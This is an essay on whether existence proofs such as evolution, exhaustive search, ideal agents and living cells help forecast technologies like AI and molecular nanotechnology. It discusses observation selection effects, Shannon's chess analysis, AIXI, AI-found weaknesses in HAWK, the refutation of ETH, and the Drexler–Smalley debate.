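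Moravec and Chalmers both argued this way. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) separates this reasoning into two arguments.

### Two arguments from evolution

What Shulman and Bostrom call the argument from problem difficulty goes roughly like this:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. So human intelligence was not very hard for evolution to produce.
3. If it was not very hard for evolution, it is not extremely hard for engineers.
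4. If it is not extremely hard for engineers, they will probably do it before too long.

The argument from evolutionary algorithms keeps the first two steps and replaces the others with a method. Programmers would write a genetic algorithm, which generates many candidate programs, scores them, copies the best ones with random changes, and repeats. The extra premise is that computers will soon be fast enough to search as much this way as natural selection did.

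Step 3 is less obvious than it looks, because foresight helps with some problems much more than others. Engineers have beaten evolution at speed and at lifting heavy loads, but nobody has built a machine that eats grass and produces a smaller copy of itself, as a cow does. Shulman and Bostrom point out that confidence in AI researchers must be based on something other than evolution. They add that someone with enough of this confidence doesn't need the evolutionary argument, since brilliant engineers could solve even a problem that was extremely hard for evolution.

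Both arguments depend on step 2. It seems to follow from step 1, but it does not.

### Why every observer finds that evolution succeeded

If intelligence evolves on one life-bearing planet in ten, the people on those planets who study their past will discover that evolution produced them. If it evolves on only one such planet in 10³⁰, the universe would have to be far larger than the part astronomers can see for intelligence to be likely to appear at all, though it may well be that large. The people on those rare planets would still make the same discovery, because only planets where intelligence evolved have anyone to study the past.

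Philosophers call this an observation selection effect. A journalist who interviews only lottery winners learns nothing about the odds of winning from the fact that everyone she meets has won. Similarly, intelligent observers are certain to find that intelligence evolved on their own planet, whether evolving it is easy or hard. Because the finding is equally likely in both cases, it can't favour either hypothesis.

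That reasoning relies on the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), which philosophers dispute. Under SSA, people should reason as if they were a random sample from all the observers in some group, such as all intelligent beings. The main rival view combines SSA with the Self-Indication Assumption (SIA), under which people should treat their own existence as evidence that there are many observers like them.

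Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the difference between SSA and SIA with a coin toss. If a fair coin lands heads, God creates ten people, each in a numbered room. If it lands tails, he creates a thousand. One of these people learns that her room number is ten or lower. Under SSA, she should think heads is 100 times as likely as tails, because everyone is in such a room if the coin landed heads, but only 1 per cent are if it landed tails. Under SIA, her existence already makes tails 100 times as likely as heads, because tails creates 100 times as many people. Her room number cancels this out, leaving even odds.

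The two principles give very different answers about evolution. Suppose someone starts out undecided about whether intelligence evolves on one planet in ten or one in 10³⁰. Under SSA, they should stay undecided, at least until they look at more detailed evidence. Under SIA, they should think the one-in-ten hypothesis is about 10²⁹ times as likely as the other, because it implies about 10²⁹ times as many observers.

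SIA would therefore save step 2 almost by itself, but it would do so without any fossil evidence, and it would outweigh nearly anything fossils could show. It also implies that anyone who gives a nonzero probability to there being infinitely many observers like herself should become certain of it. Some philosophers accept these consequences, but a forecaster who doesn't already accept them should hesitate to base a forecast about AI on SIA. SSA has problems too, because its answers depend on which observers belong in the group, but it lets the biological evidence matter.

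### Crows, octopuses and timing

Under SSA, observers are bound to find that their own ancestors evolved whatever intelligence requires, but not that anything else evolved. Suppose echolocation appears on either 1 per cent or 100 per cent of planets with observers, and the two hypotheses seemed equally likely beforehand. Finding echolocating bats on Earth then makes the second hypothesis 100 times as likely as the first.

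The useful evidence comes from clever animals outside the human line. The last common ancestor of octopuses and humans, which lived at least 560 million years ago, was a tiny wormlike creature with a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses independently evolved large nervous systems, good memories and the ability to use tools. Crows, whose ancestors split from ours about 300 million years ago, make tools from sticks and leaves, and a captive crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to pull up a bucket of food without being trained to. Elephants are a third example. Such independent evolution of similar traits, called convergent evolution, is evidence against the idea that getting from simple nervous systems to tool use and problem solving took extraordinary luck.

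This evidence is weak on the earliest and latest steps towards human-level intelligence. All these animals inherited nerve cells from a common ancestor, and if nerve cells were a fluke, every later success depended on the same fluke. (Some biologists have since argued that comb jellies evolved nerve cells separately, which would make a fluke less likely.) The shared ancestor may also have had some obscure genetic feature that made later brains possible. As for the latest steps, crows have not come close to doing algebra, and their brains may work in a way that doesn't scale up, just as a chess program can beat any human at chess without being a step towards conversation. Human-level intelligence appears to have evolved only once, but this is weaker evidence of difficulty than it seems, because the first species to get there may have stopped others from following, and humans have already driven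 many species to extinction.

The timing of evolution helps a little with the parts that convergence misses. Call a step hard if it would, on average, take longer than the whole period for which a planet stays habitable. The chance of completing n hard steps in a row within a time t then grows roughly as tⁿ. Among planets that complete them all within a habitable period T, the share that finish by time t is therefore

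(t/T)ⁿ

If Earth's habitable period is 5.5 billion years and 1.1 billion remain, humans arrived with 80 per cent of the time gone. With one hard step, 80 per cent of successful planets would have finished by that point. With seven, 21 per cent (0.8⁷) would have, which is the result the economist Robin Hanson reached. With a hundred, only about one in five billion would have. So there were probably only a handful of hard steps, and under this model it is very unlikely that more than one of them came in the 6 million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees.

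But the formula limits only the number of hard steps, not their difficulty. Hanson imagines a person with an hour to pick five locks by trial and error. Among the rare people who succeed, a lock that takes a million years on average is opened about as quickly as one that takes ten hours, in perhaps fifteen minutes. Similarly, a single step with odds of one in 10³⁰ would leave the same geological record as a much easier one.

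The physicist Brandon Carter, who began this line of work, used timing to argue that intelligence is rare. He thought that, before looking at any evidence, the average time evolution needs to produce intelligence could be almost anything, with no reason to fall near the lifetime of a star. If it were much shorter, people would probably have appeared early in Earth's history. They appeared late, so it is probably much longer. Carter's argument depends heavily on his starting guess, but it means that timing supports both sides. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the evidence under SSA gives step 2 perhaps moderate support, mainly by ruling out particular ways in which intelligence could have been hard to evolve.

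### Gödel's doubt about four billion years

Gödel expected mathematics to settle the matter, which fossils could not. In 1972 he wrote to the logician Hao Wang that he thought the mechanistic view of life was a prejudice of the time. He predicted a theorem showing that, starting from randomly scattered particles, the formation of a human body by the laws of physics within geological time is "as unlikely as the separation by chance of the atmosphere into its components".

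Aaronson sees no reason to prefer Gödel's intuition to the consensus of biologists, but he admires Gödel's phrasing. Gödel asked whether physics could produce a human body in the time available, and did not deny that it could eventually do so. We can't settle that question just from the fact that humans exist, because of the selection effect, but biologists have much other evidence.

The speed of evolution is also the right reply to creationists who compare evolution to a tornado assembling a Boeing 747 in a junkyard. A tornado could do that in principle, but the expected number of tornadoes needed grows exponentially with the number of parts. In computer simulations, evolution often finds good solutions in a number of steps that grows only polynomially. The computer scientist Leslie Valiant has begun a theory of which traits can evolve that quickly. According to Aaronson, the theory is still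 far from letting anyone calculate whether four billion years is a reasonable time for a brain to evolve. He doubts that anyone could prove Gödel's pessimistic theorem either, since mathematicians struggle to prove that even much simpler problems are slow to solve.

### What it would cost to rerun evolution

Suppose step 2 is true and engineers could get intelligence by copying evolution on a computer. Shulman and Bostrom estimated how much computation this would take. They left out the evolution of cells and metabolism, since computers already have electricity, and counted only the activity of nervous systems. There are about 10¹⁹ insects alive at once. If each has the 10⁵ neurons of a fruit fly, that makes 10²⁴ neurons, and multiplying by ten to cover all other animals makes 10²⁵. Simulating a billion years of evolution then means simulating 10²⁵ neurons for about 3 × 10¹⁶ seconds.

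The total depends on how much detail each simulated neuron needs. The largest training run with a published estimate in late 2026 is OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. *Quanti calcoli servono per far funzionare l'intelligenza artificiale* (Bhatia, 2026) puts it at just under 10²⁷ operations. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks such figures, estimates that the computation used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The table compares the computation needed to rerun evolution with that used to train Astra, and shows how long it would take training runs to reach that scale if this growth continued.

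| Model of a neuron | Operations per neuron per second | Total FLOP | Factors of ten beyond Astra | Years at fivefold growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest | 1 | 3 × 10⁴¹ | 14.5 | 21 |
| Simple | 1,000 | 3 × 10⁴⁴ | 17.5 | 25 |
| Most detailed | about 10¹⁰ | 3 × 10⁵¹ | 24.5 | 35 |

Shulman and Bostrom give a lower minimum, equivalent to about 3 × 10³⁸ FLOP, but multiplying their own inputs gives the figure in the first row. In a 2020 report, Cotra estimated the computation done over evolutionary history at about 10⁴¹ FLOP, which is 10¹⁴ times the computation used to train Astra.

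The last column is not a realistic basis for planning. Even if Astra's training had cost only $1 million, which is surely far too low, 10¹⁴ times as much computation at the same price would cost $10²⁰, or about a million years of the world's economic output. Part of the recent growth came from companies spending more, and they can't keep multiplying their budgets for another two decades.

On the other hand, evolution was an inefficient way to find intelligence. Much of the selection was for things like resisting parasites. Evolution often selected against cleverness, because big brains use energy and take years to mature, and it kept producing mutations that had always been fatal. An engineer could avoid all this, and could probably test a candidate's abilities without simulating its whole life. Shulman and Bostrom say this might reduce the compute needed by 5, 10 or 25 factors of ten, and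 that they have no good basis for choosing between these numbers. A reduction of 15 factors of ten would bring Cotra's figure below the compute used to train Astra, but a reduction of 5 would leave it nine factors of ten above. Simulating a realistic world for the creatures would increase the compute again, though Shulman and Bostrom doubt that intelligence needs one.

Companies have not tested this, because they train AI differently. A training program calculates which small adjustment to each connection in a neural network will reduce the network's errors, rather than making random changes and keeping the best. The network also learns from text written by people, whose brains evolution had already produced. Astra was trained with roughly a hundred-trillionth of the computation in Cotra's estimate, and it matched or beat professionals on about a fifth of the freelance projects in the Remote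 Labor Index. This suggests that the estimate is a very loose upper bound on the computation useful AI needs, and a poor guide to when human-level AI will arrive.

Even a loose upper bound on the compute needed depends on how lucky evolution was, since 10⁴¹ FLOP is what one successful run used. If only one run in ten succeeds, engineers should expect to need about ten runs, or 10⁴² FLOP. If one in 10³⁰ does, they might need as much as 10⁷¹ FLOP. Engineers don't have to repeat the origin of life, so luck there would not matter, but luck in the design of the first nerve cells or in the final steps from clever animals to humans could matter a great deal. The crows and octopuses are evidence only about the steps between those two stages.

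## Exhaustive search: chess, lookup tables and ideal agents

Evolution searched blindly, but it tried only a tiny share of possible animals. Some arguments about machine intelligence rely on methods that would try everything, such as every possible game or program. These methods are easy to describe and certain to work, but they take so long that knowing about them is almost useless to a forecaster. When machines have come to do such tasks, they have used other methods.

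### Perfect chess

The standard example comes from Claude Shannon's *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950), which described how a machine could in principle play perfectly. Chess has no hidden information, and a rule limiting the number of moves without a capture or a pawn move makes every game end. So the machine could follow every line of play to its end, mark each final position as a win, loss or draw, and work backwards, assuming each player picks the best move. It follows that every position is either a forced win for one side or a draw. Shannon wrote that this fact is, for practical purposes, "of the nature of an existence theorem".

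He then worked out how much computation this would take. A player usually has about 30 legal moves, so a move by each side gives roughly 1,000 possibilities, and a game in which each side makes 40 moves has about 1,000⁴⁰, or 10¹²⁰, variations. Shannon wrote that a machine checking one variation every microsecond would need "over 10⁹⁰ years" to choose its first move. His own figures imply a longer time, about 10¹⁰⁶ years. He also considered a dictionary listing the right move for every position, but it would need about 10⁴³ entries.

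These numbers apply to exhaustive search, but a game may also have a much easier method of perfect play, as Nim does. In Nim, players take turns removing matches from piles. If the pile sizes are written in binary, one above the other, and every column contains an even number of ones, the player about to move will lose against correct play. Anyone who knows this rule can play perfectly with a pencil, however many possible games there are. Shannon knew of no such rule for chess and doubted that there was one.

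He also proved that if the rules let players pass, White can always get at least a draw from the opening position. If White has a winning move, White plays it. If not, White passes and leaves Black in the same position, which has no winning move either. The proof shows that such a strategy exists, but it doesn't help White choose a move.

Shannon therefore gave up on perfect play. A century earlier, Edgar Allan Poe had argued that because a famous chess automaton sometimes lost, it must contain a hidden person. Poe was right about the person, but Shannon thought he was wrong to assume that a machine that always wins is no harder to build than one that wins occasionally. Shannon proposed a machine that looks a few moves ahead and scores the resulting positions with a rough formula: 9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight, 1 for a pawn, and small adjustments for things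 like mobility. He also sketched a version that looks deeply only at promising moves.

Later programs followed this plan but found ways to search less. For example, a program can stop examining a move as soon as it finds one reply that makes the move worse than an alternative it has already checked. With 30 choices at each turn, looking ten turns ahead means examining about 590 trillion final positions. In the best case, this method reduces that to about 49 million without making the chosen move any worse.

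IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, combined such tricks with special chips that examined about 200 million positions a second. Twenty years later, DeepMind's AlphaZero learned to judge positions by playing against itself. It beat one of the strongest conventional programs while examining roughly a thousandth as many positions a second as its opponent. Faster hardware helped, especially for Deep Blue, but at Deep Blue's speed a machine running for the age of the universe would examine only about 10²⁶ positions. Both programs played very well, but neither was the perfect player in Shannon's proof, and neither worked out whether White can force a win from the start.

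### A table of every conversation

Aaronson applies the same reasoning to Turing's test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a program and tries to tell which is which. He assumes that nobody needs to exchange more than 10²⁰ bits with someone before making up their mind. A finite table could list every possible conversation up to that length, with the reply that a particular person would give at each point. Passing the test is therefore computable, since a computer that contained the table could pass by looking up its replies.

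The philosopher Ned Block had used a similar table to argue that passing the Turing test doesn't prove intelligence, because looking up replies isn't thinking. Aaronson concludes instead that if something prevents computers from passing, it isn't a limit on what is computable.

The table would be far too large to build. Even a table of every 100-character message, using only 26 letters and a space, needs about 10¹⁴³ entries, while the observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Filling it in would also require the ability that the table was supposed to provide. Each entry records what a real person would say, so the builder needs that person, or an equally good imitation, to answer every possible message. Shannon's chess dictionary had the same problem, since he proposed getting its entries from the impossible search or from a chess master.

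Penrose believes that no computer can do what a human mathematician does. Aaronson notes that Penrose could have made a better argument from the table's size, by proposing that no program is much more efficient than the table. Any program able to pass the test would then need resources that grow exponentially with the length of the conversation, which would put human conversation beyond any computer in the observable universe. In 2011 Aaronson saw no compelling evidence for this proposal.

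Language models have since made the proposal very hard to believe. Some of them fit on a single hard disk and can hold conversations of many thousands of words. In a standard design, the computation grows at most with about the square of the conversation's length, which is polynomial. People can still argue about whether these programs would pass the strictest version of the test, but the resources they need don't grow exponentially, as the size of the table does.

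### An ideal agent and a network that must exist

The computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced a more ambitious exhaustive method in 2000. His ideal agent, AIXI, is a mathematical definition of an agent that learns about an unknown world and acts to get as much reward as it can. At each step AIXI considers every program that could have produced everything it has observed so far, given what it did. It gives each possible history of actions and observations the weight

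w(history) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(q))

where the sum covers every program q that reproduces the history, and ℓ(q) is the program's length in bits. Shorter programs count for more, so a program that is ten bits shorter gets 1,024 times the weight. AIXI uses these weights to predict what would follow from every possible sequence of future actions, and takes the first action of the best plan.

No computer can run AIXI, because some programs never stop and no method can identify all of them. AIXI is therefore not even computable, whereas the conversation table is at least that. Hutter also defined a computable version that considers only programs of up to l bits and allows each of them t steps. Its running time for each decision is on the order of

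t × 2^l

For programs of 1,000 bits (125 characters of code), 2^l is about 10³⁰¹. Few people expect a capable agent to fit in 125 characters, and each additional bit doubles the time.

AIXI is still useful to theorists, who can prove things about an exactly defined ideal. It might also persuade someone who doubted that general intelligence had any precise mathematical description. But it barely affects r, the forecast given that advanced AI is possible. Joel Veness, Hutter and colleagues later built a working approximation by restricting the class of models and sampling possible futures instead of going through them all. It learned small games such as noughts and crosses and a simplified form of poker. The agents companies now sell came mostly from a different line of research, training large neural networks on text.

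Those networks also have a possibility theorem, the universal approximation theorem. Landgrebe and Smith point out that it does not guarantee that training will find the network it shows to exist. One simple way to prove a similar result is to divide the possible inputs into small cells and give each cell its own group of units that produce the right output, which amounts to building a lookup table. A small picture of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 inputs, and dividing the range of each into ten parts gives 10⁷⁸⁴ cells.

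Mathematicians proved the theorem in 1989. Neural networks became the main method for image recognition only after 2012, when researchers had millions of labelled pictures and graphics chips fast enough to train on them. The theorem was also true in 1995, when most researchers preferred other methods, so no one could have used it to predict when networks would start to work.

### Guessing keys and breaking HAWK

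Cryptographers rely on exhaustive search being hopeless. The widely used cipher AES-128 has a secret key of 128 bits, so there are 2¹²⁸, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸, possible keys. A machine that tried 10¹⁸ keys a second would need

3.4 × 10³⁸ / 10¹⁸ = 3.4 × 10²⁰ seconds

to try them all. This is about 10¹³ years, or nearly 800 times the age of the universe. Everyone knows that the cipher is breakable in principle, and this worries nobody. The real danger is a shortcut. A method that cut the effective key length in half would leave 2⁶⁴ possibilities, which the same machine could try in 18 seconds.

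In July 2026 researchers found a shortcut of this kind in HAWK, a digital signature scheme that lets computers check who sent a message. HAWK was designed to resist quantum computers and was a candidate for an American standard. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the company's researchers found the weakness using its model Claude Mythos Preview. *Claude found mathematical flaws in two cryptographic algorithms* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model halved HAWK's key strength in 60 hours, for about $100,000.

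The attack relied on a symmetry in HAWK's mathematical structure that experts had missed during two years of review. SC Media's *AI model discovers cryptographic weaknesses in HAWK and AES* (2026) reports that the attack recovered the key of a test version of HAWK in about three hours and 42 minutes on one 96-core server. No production system used HAWK, and HAWK's designers withdrew it the day after the announcement.

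The same project had much less success against AES. Claude made an existing attack 200 to 800 times faster, but only on a weakened form of AES-128 that scrambles the data in seven rounds instead of ten. SC Media notes that even that attack needs an impractical number of messages chosen by the attacker. If trying all the keys of the full cipher became 800 times faster, the search would still take about as long as the universe has existed. Before the project, an outsider who knew only the number of keys could not have guessed that one scheme would lose half its strength and the other would remain secure.

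### Theorems found without enumeration

Enumerating every possible proof never helped mathematicians with a hard problem, but in 2026 AI systems began to solve such problems in large numbers. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 were solved in six months, more than from 1992 through 2025 combined. The previous record for a full year was four. Only about a fifth of the AI systems' results among the top 300 problems were counterexamples, compared with a quarter of recent human results.

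The amount of computing behind these results shows how far the systems were from enumeration. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) examines 372 results that OpenAI released on 6 October. It estimates that each took about three hours of computing, or very roughly 1 to 20 million tokens (words or pieces of words). Suppose each token took a trillion operations. Twenty million tokens would then take 2 × 10¹⁹ operations, or about 2⁶⁴. A program that checked one string per operation could use them to check every string of eight one-byte characters, which is too short to state most theorems, let alone prove them.

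OpenAI posed about 4,000 problems to the model, and more than nine in ten produced no result in the release. By OpenAI's count, the model fully solved 63 per cent of the other 372, or about 6 per cent of all the problems posed. That is an extraordinary number of solved problems, but a machine that could find every proof of reasonable length would have solved far more.

Complexity theorists call the question of whether such a machine is possible "P versus NP". P is the class of problems that a computer can solve efficiently, and NP is the class of problems whose solutions it can check efficiently. If P equalled NP, a computer could efficiently find any formal proof that wasn't too long. P versus NP is one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each in 2000, and a proof that P = NP might make it possible to solve the other six. Almost all complexity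 theorists believe that P and NP differ.

Lance Fortnow, a complexity theorist, retells the joke in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), a post on Computational Complexity, the blog he shares with William Gasarch. In 2022 he had argued that machine learning was bringing most of the benefits of P = NP without P having to equal NP, but he thought AI was a long way from filling in the details of his informal proofs. He admits he didn't imagine that it would find the proofs itself within five years. Few people were better placed to expect this, and he had already seen that these benefits didn't require an efficient method for every case.

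Many of the new theorems are about what is possible in principle. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) says he knows of no direct practical use for any of the results in OpenAI's release, though he is confident that some of the ideas will eventually have one. As an example of a result nobody will use soon, he gives a method for computing the Fourier transform, a basic tool of signal processing, in about n × (log n)^0.9999999999999 steps, where the usual method takes n × log n. On a billion data points, this would reduce the number of steps by about three parts in ten trillion, before counting any extra overhead.

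### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

The most striking theorem of this kind came later the same month and concerned exhaustive search. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether a list of conditions can all hold at once, each of a form like "x is true or y is false or z is true". There are 2ⁿ ways to set n variables to true or false. Researchers had found methods that take about 1.31ⁿ steps, or 2^(0.39n), but nobody had found one that avoids exponential growth.

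In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which holds that there is some constant c above zero such that every method for 3-SAT takes at least 2^(cn) steps on the hardest cases. A stronger version holds that as the conditions in such problems get longer, the best possible running time approaches 2ⁿ. Theorists used the two hypotheses to argue that hundreds of other problems have no fast method.

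In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each refuted both hypotheses with computer-checked proofs. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) states that an internal Claude model found the core of the method on 16 October, writing 14 million tokens with no human input. *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) reports that a simpler refutation followed within about a month.

The notation 2^o(n) means that the exponent grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of n. However small a constant c someone picks, the method eventually takes fewer than 2^(cn) steps. For both companies' methods the exponent is at most a constant times

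n × log log n / √(log n)

The last factor shrinks extremely slowly. The table shows the exponent as n increases, with base-2 logarithms and on the very generous assumption that the constant is 1.

| Number of variables n | Exponent |
|---|---|
| 2¹⁶ (65,536) | 1.00 n |
| 2⁶⁴ | 0.75 n |
| 2²⁵⁶ | 0.50 n |
| 2¹⁰²⁴ | 0.31 n |
| 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ | 0.19 n |

The observable universe contains about 2²⁶⁶ atoms. Even with one variable for every atom, the new exponent would be about 0.5n, worse than the 0.39n researchers already had.

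The real constants are far larger. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated the input size at which OpenAI's method stops trying every possibility. The better of its two versions is still an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses (the conditions in the list). So on any input that fits in any computer's memory, the method that refuted the hypothesis still does the exhaustive search that the hypothesis was supposed to make unavoidable.

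Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, looked for the formula size at which Anthropic's method would become faster than the best earlier ones. For counting the solutions of formulas with one clause per variable, he lowered that size from 2³³⁸⁵⁸ clauses to about 2⁴²⁰. For general 3-SAT, his improved estimate still has more than eight billion binary digits. He also proved, within a simplified model of the running time, that no method with the same basic structure can be faster than the earlier ones on general 3-SAT below about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables. Better programming won't make this method usable, though a different kind of method might be.

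Engineers have been solving large 3-SAT problems for decades. Their programs mostly use conflict-driven clause learning. The program guesses values until it reaches a contradiction, works out which guesses caused it, and adds a condition that rules out that combination. These programs can take exponential time on hard cases, but they routinely handle formulas with millions of variables that come from checking chip designs. Fortnow predicts that no version of the new algorithm will ever beat them. Engineers got useful results while most theorists believed the hypothesis, and its refutation has not given them a faster program.

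The refutation matters more to theory, though less than it might seem. Fortnow explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that the hardness results that rested on the hypothesis have lost their support but may still be true. The new method also brings no improvement for the travelling salesman problem (finding the shortest round trip through n cities), because translating it into 3-SAT creates too many variables.

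Theorists already have a weaker replacement for ETH. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) argue in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* that it is still plausible that no method for 3-SAT reduces the exponent to a power of n below 1, such as n^0.9. With a million variables, an exponent of n^0.9 would be about 250,000 instead of a million. The October methods save far less than that, and P versus NP is still open.

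### What a failed search for shortcuts is worth

Before October 2026, the main evidence for the hypothesis was that many clever people had failed to find a faster method. Such a failure is real evidence, and how strong it is depends on how likely they would have been to succeed. Let s be a person's initial credence that a shortcut exists. Let f be the chance that experts would have missed it so far if it did exist. After the experts fail, the credence should become

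s × f / (s × f + 1 − s)

Suppose s is 0.5. If the experts had a 10 per cent chance of missing a real shortcut (f = 0.1), their failure to find one should lower the credence that one exists to 9 per cent. If f was 0.5, the credence should fall only to 33 per cent. HAWK survived two years of expert review and the Exponential Time Hypothesis survived 27 years, and both then fell to AI systems within days. This suggests that f was higher than many people had assumed, at least in these two cases. It doesn't suggest that a shortcut always exists, since people hear much more about schemes that break than about those that hold.

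The same calculation applies to the argument that AI can't do some task soon because the only known method takes exponential time. That argument is only as good as its estimate of f, and we should trust it less when a new kind of searcher arrives. Showing that the task is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as everything in NP, doesn't strengthen the argument, because chip designers solve NP-hard problems every week without solving the worst cases.

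But someone who knows that a shortcut exists still needs to know whether anyone can use it. A person who was certain in 2025 that the Exponential Time Hypothesis was false would have been right, but would still have made a bad forecast if they expected faster chip design. The new attack on HAWK, by contrast, was fast enough to recover a key from a test version in an afternoon, which ended the scheme's candidacy.

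Cryptographers can't wait for proof either way, so they leave a margin. AES also comes with 256-bit keys. If a shortcut halved their effective length, an attacker would still face 2¹²⁸ possibilities, which would take about 10¹³ years to search at 10¹⁸ a second.

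## Molecular nanotechnology: from living cells to designed assemblers

Supporters of molecular nanotechnology, which means building things with each atom in a chosen place, can point to living cells as working examples, whereas Shannon could only describe a machine that plays perfect chess. A cell contains thousands of ribosomes, molecular machines about 20 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre) across. A ribosome joins amino acids into a protein in the order given by instructions copied from the cell's genes. Some of those proteins become parts of new ribosomes. So machines the size of large molecules can build to a plan and help build more of themselves. Zyvex Labs, a company that works on atomic-scale manufacturing, calls life "empirical proof of functioning molecular machines".

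The American engineer K. Eric Drexler turned this observation into a proposal. According to *Feasibility of Molecular Manufacturing*, a page from the Foresight Institute, which he co-founded, Drexler suggested in 1981 that machines could build complex objects by holding reactive molecules in exactly the right positions. In 1986 he gave the name "assembler" to a device that could bond atoms in virtually any stable pattern.

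Ribosomes make only proteins, so they are a long way from a machine that can make almost anything. Drexler tried to show by calculation that such a machine is possible, mainly in *Nanosystems* (1992). He proposed machines with parts of diamond or similarly stiff materials, and used known physics to work out how they would behave.

Stiffness matters because heat makes every part of a molecular machine jitter. If a part has stiffness s, its typical displacement is

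√(kT/s)

where T is the absolute temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature, a part with a stiffness of 0.1 newtons per metre strays by about 0.2 nanometres, which is more than the distance between neighbouring carbon atoms in diamond. A part a hundred times stiffer strays by only 0.02 nanometres, so it could aim at one atom without hitting the next.

Small parts also travel shorter distances, so a machine a million times smaller can repeat its movements about a million times as often. According to a list on Open Philanthropy's website, Drexler calculated that his factories would assemble a one-kilogram object in under three hours and could double their own equipment in the same time.

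### Exploratory engineering

Drexler calls his method exploratory engineering. Robin Hanson's *My Critique Of Drexler*, on Overcoming Bias, quotes him describing it as the study of "the timeless implications of known physical law" rather than the consequences of what people do at a particular time. The engineer picks a design simple enough to analyse with existing theory, leaves generous margins where the theory is uncertain, and concludes that some device at least this good is physically possible. The design need not be the best or cheap, because nobody plans to build it soon. Nanotechnology Now quotes Drexler as saying that such work aims only to find "lower bounds" on what physically possible devices could do.

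Drexler's favourite precedent is rocketry. In 1903 the Russian schoolteacher Konstantin Tsiolkovsky published an analysis of space travel by rocket, based on the equation

gain in speed = u × ln(m₀/m₁)

where u is the speed of the exhaust, m₀ is the rocket's mass with fuel and m₁ its mass without. A rocket with an exhaust speed of 4 kilometres a second that has to gain 8 must start with e², or about 7.4, times its empty mass. Such a rocket is hard to build but not absurd. Futurismic's *Predicting future technologies with Eric Drexler* (2009) quotes Drexler's point that in the early twentieth century people understood the physics of rockets well, but lacked the engineering and metalworking to make large ones. The first satellite reached orbit 54 years after Tsiolkovsky's paper, and nothing in his equation could have told him how long it would take.

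The National Research Council's *A Matter of Size* (2006), a review of American nanotechnology research that Congress had ordered, also compares Drexler's work to Tsiolkovsky's, but it adds a comparison to studies of space elevators, cables that would carry cargo into orbit. Rockets now fly every week, but nobody has built a space elevator. Both ideas started with respectable calculations about devices that nobody could yet make, so such calculations are not enough to show whether a device will eventually be built.

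In Foresight Institute's *Paths, Pioneers, and Progress*, Drexler and his co-authors write that people can calculate how molecular machines will behave but can only guess how long they will take to develop. Exploratory engineering can therefore raise q, the credence that a designed assembler is possible, well beyond what cells alone justify, but it gives much less reason to change r, the forecast given that one is possible. It shows engineers what they might aim for, and *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* argues that refusing to think systematically about machines we can't build yet is likely to delay them. That seems right, but it is a reason to fund some design work, not to expect success by any particular year.

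### Drexler against Smalley

Richard Smalley, a Rice University chemist who won a Nobel Prize for the discovery of fullerenes, thought assemblers were impossible. He gave two reasons in *Scientific American* in 2001. The first, which he called the fat fingers problem, was that an assembler would need many tiny fingers to control all the atoms taking part in a reaction, and there would not be room for them because the fingers are made of atoms too. The second, the sticky fingers problem, was that atoms would bond to the fingers and not come off.

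*Nanotechnology* (Baum, 2003) introduced four letters in which Drexler and Smalley argued about Smalley's claim that an assembler would need "fingers" to hold individual atoms. Drexler wrote first and complained that none of his proposals contained such fingers. His assemblers would position whole reactive molecules, whose atoms stay attached to their neighbours without being held. Enzymes, the proteins that speed up reactions in cells, do precise chemistry without fingers, and so do ribosomes.

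Smalley was willing to discuss enzymes, but he replied that they work only in water and that living things can't make silicon crystals, steel, or most of the other materials of modern technology. He also asked where a tiny robot would get its enzymes and how it would notice when one was damaged.

Drexler answered that his factories would contain no enzymes. They would resemble ordinary factories, with computers, conveyors and positioning arms. The arms would bring molecules together, instead of relying on random motion as reactions in solution do. This would prevent most unwanted reactions, because molecules would never meet the wrong reactants. With well-chosen molecules, he said, such a machine could perform a million steps a second as reliably as a computer switches its circuits.

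In his last letter, Smalley said that a robot arm pushing two molecules together will certainly cause a reaction, but usually not the one you want. He argued that the atoms must follow a particular path through a space with many dimensions, and that guiding them takes something very much like an enzyme. He had never seen a convincing argument that more than "a very, very short list" of reactions would work reliably under mechanical control.

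Smalley's argument about fingers fails because it is about a machine Drexler had not proposed. He also overstated the need for water. The National Research Council points out that the proteins that make oxygen in photosynthesis don't operate in a watery environment. Smalley never named a law of nature that forbids assemblers, and he ended by treating Drexler's failure to supply a working strategy as a tacit admission that the idea cannot work, which does not follow.

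Enzymes and ribosomes showed that precise molecular construction is possible. However, once Drexler had excluded them from the factory, he could no longer use them as examples of how it would work. The length of Smalley's list was the right thing to argue about, but in 2003 neither man had experiments that could settle it.

### Where cells stop being an existence proof

Cells prove that molecular machines with soft parts can work in water at ordinary temperatures, with random thermal motion delivering the next molecule, and that such machines can copy themselves and build things as large as whales. This does not prove that machines with diamond-like parts can do the same in a vacuum, with arms and conveyors delivering the molecules. Certain algae grow glass shells and some bacteria grow magnetic crystals, but they grow these hard solids out of solution. No known organism builds a solid by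 placing its atoms one after another with a rigid tool.

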